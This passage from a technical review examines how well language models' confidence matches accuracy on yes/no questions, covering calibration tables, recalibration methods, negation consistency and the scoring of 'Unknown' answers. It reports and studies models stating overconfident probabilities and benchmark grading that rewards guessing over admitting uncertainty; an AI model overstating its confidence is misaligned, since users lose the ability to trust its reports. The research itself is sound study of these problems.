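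The method also needs a good value for $\pi$. When Srey and colleagues kept $\pi$ at 0.5 but varied the actual share of false claims from 10% to 90%, ECE rose to as much as 0.4. Supplying the actual share lowered ECE to as little as 0.04.

### Results on BoolQ

Michael and colleagues used six question sets. The table gives their results for stated confidence on BoolQ, without its passages.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | ECE |
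|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 86.1% | 82.6% | −3.5 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 92.0% | 7.7 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 93.3% | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.9% | 92.9% | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 95.6% | 11.1 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 78.2% | 89.8% | 11.6 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.6% | 90.6% | 12.0 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.1% | 95.6% | 12.4 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 99.4% | 14.5 | 0.15 |
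| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 99.3% | 14.8 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 0.17 |

Newer models have since succeeded all 11 models in the table, so it isn't a guide to current products. For the ten overconfident models, expected calibration error (ECE) is almost equal to overconfidence, so they were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence.

Some of the gap may come from BoolQ's imperfect labels. The study kept only the 2,503 of 3,270 questions that every model answered in a usable form. It also dropped replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so the results leave out some cases in which a model expressed uncertainty.

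Unlike the other models, GPT-o3 was well calibrated on BoolQ, partly because the test's difficulty happened to match its average confidence of about 82%. Its confidence was about the same on a set of logic puzzles and a set of science questions, where its accuracy was 97% and 98%. Across the six sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard sets and were underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when accuracy changes more with difficulty than confidence does.

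Calibration on BoolQ doesn't predict calibration on another yes/no task. In the test where models judged supplied answers, 52% of those answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models on BoolQ, gave them an average confidence of 96% and had the worst ECE of any model, at 0.45, compared with 0.02 for GPT-o3.

Xie and colleagues provide newer BoolQ results, using renormalised token probabilities and questions that come with their passages:

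| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4% | 0.817 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3 30B | 89.1% | 0.778 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.9% | 0.788 | 0.154 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.5% | 0.747 | 0.129 |
| GLM-4 9B | 88.3% | 0.826 | 0.037 |

For the Qwen and Gemma models, ECE is nearly as large as the error rate. Qwen3 4B was wrong on 15.6% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.149, which is what a model with that error rate would get if its confidence averaged about 99%. Its confidences were almost all close to 1, but its AUROC of 0.817 shows that the small differences between them still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration can use such differences.

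### What post-training changes

According to Mariya's summary, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 later showed that the model was less well calibrated after post-training, the stage when developers train a text-predicting base model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks approve of.

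A chat model differs from its base model in its post-training and its use of a chat template, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured the two effects separately in six open models on four-option questions. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the template, and 0.22 with it. Post-training thus caused more than four-fifths of the increase. Its effect ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. ECE should also rise on yes/no questions, since extreme probabilities are as possible with two options as with four, but the increase may differ in size.

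A further experiment presented each model with the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The gap was 16 points with P(True), 18 points with a stated percentage and 27 points with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The gaps for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 8, 11 and 22 points. The paper therefore recommends putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking the model how confident it is.

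That advice needs testing on yes/no questions before anyone adopts it. The main experiment presented all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence would improve calibration on such a set. On a yes/no test where a model is 85% accurate and only slightly overconfident, lowering its confidence by 16 points would leave it underconfident. The bias also appeared with free-form answers, so it isn't just a product of the experiment's design. It may also have affected Michael and colleagues' test with supplied answers, because their prompt told the models that the answers were the models' own.

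On true/false statements, by contrast, Srey and colleagues found that post-training improved the ECE of their likelihood method, from 0.140 for base models to 0.088 for post-trained models with a chat template. But AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.652, meaning the probabilities had become worse at separating true statements from false ones, which ECE alone would not show.

### Why the training method matters

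Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers by minimising log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best the model can do is to report the true probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for good answers. Suppose "yes" is correct with probability $p$, the model says "yes" with probability $q$, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

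$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

When $p = 0.6$, the reward is 0.52 for honest probabilities ($q = 0.6$) and 0.60 for certainty ($q = 1$), so training pushes $q$ towards 1, just as absolute error rewards overstated confidence. A reward that includes a proper score for confidence wouldn't have this flaw.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The BoolQ results were:

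| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 0.817 | 0.149 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.3% | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| GRPO | 87.7% | 0.819 | 0.120 |
| DPO | 89.2% | 0.761 | 0.105 |

GRPO and DPO lowered ECE, but mainly because the models made fewer errors. After GRPO, the error rate was 12.3% and ECE was 0.120, so confidence was still close to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the miscalibration, but its training data covered the same seven tasks as the evaluation, including BoolQ. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn calibrated confidence for familiar kinds of question, but not that it would be well calibrated on new ones.

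Supervised fine-tuning can also make confidence scores less reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured 12 kinds of confidence score over ten passes through the training data. A measure of how well confidence ranks answers fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

For models that reason before answering, how well confidence matches accuracy also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a larger model guides the smaller one token by token through the smaller model's own attempts. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens over the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, the distilled model's confidence before any reasoning predicted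 which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.734. The reinforcement-learning model's AUROC was 0.255, which means it tended to be more confident on the problems it failed.

The order reversed after the reasoning. Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the 10% of each model's solutions with the highest confidence. Compared with a vote among all solutions, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-learning model and lowered it from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one. In the later part of the distilled model's reasoning, confidence had become higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

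These figures come from mathematics problems and a single model family, so they can't be used to predict results on BoolQ. The practical point still applies, because P(yes) measured before the reasoning can give a different indication of which answers to trust than P(yes) measured after it.

Developers' training recipes may affect calibration more than the general type of training does. Müller and colleagues found that two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, put almost all the probability on one option, as many ordinary post-trained models do. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more and were often as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The models differed by developer rather than by size. Nobody outside these companies can say which training step is responsible without access to the training details.

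### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence values without changing the model. An analyst fits a function from raw to corrected probabilities using questions with known answers, then applies it to the model's probabilities on new questions.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $\tau$, by which it divides the model's scores. For two answers,

$$P_\tau(\text{yes}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_{yes} - u_{no}}{\tau}\right)$$

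A temperature $\tau$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The analyst usually picks the $\tau$ with the lowest log loss. In the 100-question example, this $\tau$ is about 1.43, which changes the three confidence levels from 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57. ECE drops from 0.07 to 0.02, but this result is optimistic because $\tau$ was fitted and scored on the same questions. The answers don't change, because any probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5.

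For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a bias towards "yes" or "no". Platt scaling can, because it has a second number:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(a(u_{yes} - u_{no}) + b\big)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.49$, a P(yes) of 0.45 becomes 0.57, and the answer switches from "no" to "yes". Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/\tau$ and $b = 0$. Srey and colleagues' correction for the share of true claims works like $b$.

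Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a step function that never decreases, merging neighbouring groups if accuracy falls as confidence rises. In the example, accuracy already rises with confidence, so the method would replace 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.90, 0.70 and 0.53. If the middle group had only 15 correct answers out of 30, its accuracy of 50% would be below the bottom group's 53%. Isotonic regression would then merge the two and give all 60 answers a confidence of 31/60 = 0.52. The method can correct distortions of almost any shape, but with few questions it fits noise. It can also handle a stated confidence of 100%, for which the other two methods would need an infinite score.

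The Venn-Abers method runs isotonic regression twice for each new question, once as if the outcome were negative and once as if it were positive. Take a new answer at confidence 0.60 in the example, with "correct" as the positive outcome. Adding it as a wrong answer gives $p_0$ = 16/31 = 0.516, and adding it as a correct one gives $p_1$ = 17/31 = 0.548. The method then combines them:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = 0.531$$

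The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ shows how much the estimate depends on a single question. With three earlier answers at that level instead of 30, the gap would be 0.25. The method guarantees that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, provided that old and new questions come from the same source in random order. It can't identify which one, because that depends on the unknown answer.

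Giovannotti and Gammerman applied the Venn-Abers method to P(yes) from Llama 2 7B, using 2,541 BoolQ questions for fitting and 10,156 for testing. They compared it with temperature scaling over a wide range of temperatures. With "Yes" and "No" tokens that start a word, the best temperature was about 1.8 when they computed probabilities over the whole vocabulary and about 33 when they used only the two tokens. A temperature of 33 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.53, so the raw two-token confidences were far too high. With the other pair of tokens, no temperature worked for the whole-vocabulary version. The Venn-Abers method kept ECE low for both pairs at every temperature of 1 or more, and left AUROC on P(yes) about the same. This is good evidence that a flexible correction can fix a badly scaled P(yes), but it comes from one small, old model and required many labelled questions.

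### A lower ECE without better information

Mariya's medical study shows how little a repaired ECE can mean. It tested Jais and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on English and Arabic exam questions with four to six options. Raw ECE ranged from 0.242 to 0.486, and a single temperature for each model and language removed 82% to 93% of it:

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
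|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

After scaling, Jais had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in English than Qwen. But 98% of Jais's Arabic confidences fell into two bins centred near 0.27 and 0.35, close to its overall accuracy, so they were almost useless for choosing which answers to trust. Qwen's English confidences ranged from 0.27 to 0.83, and keeping only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence cut its error rate from 44% to 10%.

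Changing the temperature can't change AUROC on yes/no questions, because it only divides the difference between the two options' scores and so leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. With more options, it can change that order. The Gemini models' stated confidences on BoolQ, which averaged over 99%, probably have the same limit as yes/no scores. A correction could lower them to about 85%, but it couldn't separate answers that had the same stated confidence.

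A correction works only for questions like those used to fit it. GPT-4o was overconfident by 8 points on BoolQ and underconfident by 5 on the science questions. A temperature fitted on BoolQ would lower its confidence on both and worsen its calibration on the science questions.

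## Does confidence stay consistent when a question is negated or reworded?

Unlike calibration, consistency can be measured without knowing the correct answers. If a model gives "The San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup" a probability of 0.1, it should give "The San Jose Sharks have never won a Stanley Cup" 0.9, because exactly one of the two is true. Some models fail this test by a wide margin, and some also change their confidence when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

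### The negation test

For any claim $c$, the two probabilities should satisfy

$$P(c) + P(\text{not } c) = 1$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to both statements about the Sharks. The probabilities sum to 1.4 instead of 1, and a program that accepts every claim above 0.5 would accept both. Since one statement is true and the other false, the model's average Brier score is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29, whichever one is true. This is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to both.

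Someone who treats these probabilities as fair prices for bets is guaranteed to lose money. They would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the Sharks have won and $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the Sharks haven't, spending $1.40 to get back $1. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase that profit tenfold.

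The second statement must be the exact negation of the first. In FOLIO's turkey example, "The premises prove that Joey is a wild turkey" and "The premises prove that Joey is not a wild turkey" are both false, so a model can rightly give both a probability near 0. The exact negation of the first is "The premises do not prove that Joey is a wild turkey." Negating a claim may also require changing numbers in the prompt. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests prompts that include other agents' estimates. When the claim is negated, each estimate $r$ becomes $1 - r$, while the factual evidence stays the same.

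### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias on nine legal-text tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun compared a neutral wording, which offered two options such as "Valid" or "Void", with questions such as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

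Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. These are the counts for the 3,394 English questions:

| Model | Second option, neutral wording | "No" to "Is this…?" | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | "Yes" to either, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
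| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

The first two columns support Braun's conclusion, but the last doesn't. In the first two, changing to a plain yes/no question made the negative answer 31% to 203% more common. In the last, a consistent model would answer "yes" to either "agree" or "disagree" on each question, for a total of 3,394 "yes" answers. GPT-4o came close to that total, but the other four models exceeded it by 20% to 30%.

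The difference comes from Braun's choice of baseline. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compared how often each model answered "no" with how often it had picked the second option under the neutral wording. But a model that answers "no" when asked if it disagrees that a clause is valid is choosing the first option. All five models answered "no" less often than they had picked the first option under the neutral wording. Braun's data show that wording affects answers a great deal, but not that models prefer "no" regardless of its meaning.

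Other studies report a preference for "no" as well. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate "no" bias on yes/no datasets in every model it tested, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions were usually less biased. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) traced the bias to missing knowledge, because models tended to say "no" when they didn't know the answer. Supplying relevant context generally reduced the bias, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

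A broader test suggests that the direction depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One states that Savir must be at the party, then asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", and it becomes "no" if the question starts with "Is it false that". Let $A_{yes}$ be the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes", and $A_{no}$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

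$$\text{bias} = A_{yes} - A_{no}, \qquad \text{competence floor} = \min(A_{yes}, A_{no})$$

A model that always says "yes" has a bias of 1 and a floor of 0, and random guessing gives a floor of 0.5. These five models show the range:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Bias | Competence floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | −0.25 | 0.570 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | +0.10 | 0.642 |
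| Gemma 4 E2B | 59.0% | −0.66 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | +0.84 | 0.095 |

Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Only nine had a floor above 0.5. Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning where they could, so models that normally reason before answering may do better in practice.

The wording of the negation had a large effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was 52.3% when questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 33.6% when they used "not correct" and "not valid" instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that the model understood the question differently. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that…?" often invites a "yes", so counting all these answers as failures of logic seems harsh. A negation test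 should avoid the ambiguity by putting "not" inside the statement, as in "Is it true that the clause is not valid?"

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that even when a yes/no question is clear, a single answer token combines the model's verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and that word's position in the list of options. A model could favour any of the three. In 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas, ten leading models showed widespread bias, but its source differed from model to model.

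### A bias that ECE can miss

A model can lean towards "yes" and still have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose it answers 100 questions as follows:

| Answer | Answer confidence | P(yes) | Questions | Correct | Label is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 30 (60%) |
| "No" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50 | 40 | 10 (20%) |

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, each with confidence 0.7, and gets 70 right. Expected calibration error (ECE) computed on answer confidence is 0, because all the answers fall into one group whose accuracy matches its confidence. ECE computed on P(yes) is 0.10, because the answers split into two groups that are each off by 0.10. The 50 "yes" answers have a P(yes) of 0.7, but only 60% of their labels are "yes". The 50 "no" answers have a P(yes) of 0.3, but only 20% of their labels are "yes". The P(yes) values add up to 50 expected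 "yes" labels, but there are only 40.

Platt scaling can correct this bias by shifting every score towards "no". With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.49$, the two values of P(yes) become 0.59 and 0.21, and ECE on P(yes) falls to about 0.01.

Negation pairs can reveal the same bias without labels, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Suppose a model's P(yes) is always 0.1 too high. If the correct values are 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation, the model gives 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2. Averaging 0.7 with 1 − 0.5 cancels the bias and gives 0.6. Negation pairs can't reveal a misconception, however. If a model gives a false claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the two still sum to 1 even though both are badly wrong.

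### Tests of the probability axioms

The size of the violation depends on the model and on how researchers obtain the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. Some items, for example, were about whether one sentence proves another, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", making 480 pairs of questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8 27B.

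| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's token probabilities rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs. Inconsistency was worst for the label "entailment", which means that the first sentence proves the second. "The label is entailment" got 0.11 on average and "The label is not entailment" got 0.42, for a total of 0.53 when the two should sum to 1. Qwen's token probabilities were not much more consistent when confidence was high, whereas Jev's inconsistencies nearly disappeared when it was confident.

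Jev did less well when Li and colleagues asked it "Is it true that the label is X?" for each of three labels. Exactly one label applies, so the three answers should sum to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. Anyone who asks a separate yes/no question about each option should therefore not assume that the answers sum to 1. Other models may be more coherent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly.

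The axioms also require that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, never broke this rule in the English cases, and the other two broke it in at most 10% of them.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) reported a much higher failure rate on a related rule, using two-step short-answer questions. They compared confidence on the full question with confidence on the second step alone, after supplying the answer to the first. The second step can't be harder than the full question, so confidence on it should be at least as high, but a Qwen reasoning model was less confident on it 31% of the time. The rule also holds for yes/no questions, but we can't assume the 31% rate does. Sampling noise may explain part of that rate, because the paper measured confidence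 by agreement among 16 replies. If a model gave its main answer 80% of the time on both questions, chance alone would make it appear less confident on the second step in about 41% of cases. Violations were less common with stated confidence and P(True), but only because nearly all of those values were close to 1.

A more demanding test uses the law of total probability. If $z$ stands for the possible states of something unknown, then

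$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives the example of a textile plant that may close, with reports from careful and careless sources. Based on the records in the prompt, one newspaper has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall probability of closing, $P(X)$, is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these quantities in a separate call, then compared each model's direct answer for $P(X)$ with the value implied by its other answers.

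GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points for a probability near 50%. All seven models usually passed simpler tests, such as whether $P(X)$ and $P(\text{not } X)$ sum to 1. A model that does well on negation pairs can therefore still be incoherent on problems with more steps.

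### Rewording the question or the text

Small changes to the instructions seem to have little effect on confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short-answer questions, keeping each question the same but wording the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten measures of confidence. On the science questions, where the answer kept its meaning, the average standard deviation in confidence across versions was between 0.01 and 0.11.

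Some confidence measures were steady because they changed little even when the answer's meaning changed. For the same science question, a model's stated confidence differed by only about 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. On a yes/no question, such a measure could give "yes" and "no" nearly the same high confidence and fail the negation test. P(True) distinguished these answers better, with a difference of 0.18, but was less steady when the instructions changed.

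Rewording the question itself may have more effect. Matta and colleagues found an average difference of 0.163 between the confidences for two phrasings of the same fact. But they again used only 16 replies per phrasing. At a true confidence of 0.8, sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.11. Hasan and colleagues found that replacing "Is it true that" with "Does it follow that" or similar phrases moved average accuracy by less than 4 points, while the spread among negated questions was 29 points.

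Rewriting the text a model has to judge can do much more damage. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested whether three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could tell real news articles from fake ones. The attacks used a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. Across three datasets, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 because the models stayed confident. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B started with 87% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.016, but its accuracy fell to 37% under the worst attack.

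Rewriting the articles in a neutral or objective tone changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. The models probably used style as evidence of truth, and the attacks were designed to make that evidence misleading. This isn't incoherence, since different texts can justify different probabilities. The effect may not be specific to judging truth, because Singh and colleagues didn't test the models on another task with the same rewritten articles. GPT-3.5 also wrote all the rewrites in different tones, and its sensational style may be unusually uniform. Even so, good calibration on ordinary articles didn't ensure good calibration on rewritten ones.

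### Incoherent or only noisy?

Matta and colleagues point out that when a model fails these tests, either its beliefs are incoherent or the measure doesn't reflect them faithfully, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

Potash separated the two partly by asking some questions in three wordings. Suppose the direct answer exceeds the implied one by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 log-odds in the three wordings. The gap persists, so repeating the question won't remove it. If the gaps are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average zero and look like noise. Let $\bar{r}_i$ be the average gap for item $i$ over the three wordings, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings. The size of the persistent part is then

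$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{r}_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}$$

where subtracting $\sigma^2/3$ removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. If the result under the root is negative, the persistent part counts as zero.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 log-odds. GLM's persistent part was only 0.11, with an uncertainty range that included zero, so averaging over wordings should remove much of its inconsistency. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Four of the seven models had a persistent part clearly above zero, although GPT-6.1 Sol's was just 0.08. The gaps mostly differed in size and direction from item to item, so a fixed correction such as Platt scaling's $b$ couldn't remove them.

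Random variation doesn't explain Jev's violations either, since repeating identical requests would produce an average violation of only 0.013, and Li and colleagues measured 0.064. The wording might explain them. "The label is not X" and "The label is either Y or Z" mean the same thing in their test, but Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average. For Qwen, part of the problem must come from how confidence was measured, because token probabilities suggested a bias towards "no" and stated probabilities suggested a bias towards "yes".

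*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* notes that each call to a model is a separate context and nothing forces the answers to match, so such disagreements are to be expected. The best models were consistent to within about 2 points even when Potash asked for each quantity separately, so the evidence doesn't support the view that models have no stable probabilities at all. For less consistent models, P(yes) applies to a particular combination of model, wording and method, and changing any of these could change the number.

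Inconsistency can help to find errors. In all seven models in Potash's study, larger gaps between the direct answer and the implied probability went with larger errors. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 log-odds had about two to five times the error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that disagree can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which estimate to trust, and the implied probability was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases.

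## How should an "Unknown" answer be scored?

A model that is unsure of its answer can guess or reply "Unknown". The better choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Any scoring rule has to assign a value to this difference, most commonly zero, which rewards guessing.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "Unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, for some $t$ between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns on average

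$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a higher expected score than the 0 for "Unknown" exactly when the probability $p$ that the answer is correct exceeds the threshold $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct.

Rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors gives the same threshold. If a correct answer scores 1, "Unknown" scores $t$ and a wrong answer scores 0, then answering scores $p$ on average, which beats abstaining when $p > t$. Subtracting $t$ from these scores and dividing by $1-t$ gives the first set of scores, so both versions rank models in the same order. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the second version because it is easier to understand. *Can Language Models Learn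 When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the first version by $1-t$, so a correct answer scores $1-t$, "Unknown" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t$.

Any sensible set of payoffs implies a threshold. If a correct answer earns $r_c$, an abstention $r_a$ and a wrong answer $r_w$, then

$$t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 1.4/2 = 0.7.

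C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for character-reading machines, which could reject a character and leave it for a person to inspect. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) restated the rule and worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. The machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold $t$. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer characters. Chow's own threshold is $1-t$, so a high value of it means few rejections.

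### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so $t = 0$ and an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "Unknown". Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that with fixed answer options, guessing raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing. The incentive to guess is especially strong on yes/no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time.

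Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring of abstentions matters because developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores. As an example, they compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short-answer factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones gives −56.2 for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining, not from being less able to answer the questions.

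They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models tested but raised their scores under a rule of +1 for correct, −1 for wrong and 0 for abstaining. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while the score under this rule rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The method would probably work less well on yes/no questions, because two random guesses agree half the time.

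These results show that accuracy gives the wrong incentive, but not how much of models' guessing that incentive explains. Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. They show that even a model trained on error-free text makes errors on facts that rarely appear in it, such as an obscure person's birthday. Their lower bound on the error rate is strongest when each question has many possible wrong answers, so it is much less informative for yes/no questions. The argument about grading doesn't depend on the number of wrong answers.

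Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model can't adjust to a penalty it doesn't know about. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests the separate question of whether open models follow a stated rule. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

### With two answers, the penalty must be larger than the reward

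A calibrated model that picks the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time at every confidence level, so it never gains by abstaining when $t$ is 0.5 or less. Chow observed the same thing about sorting patterns into two classes.

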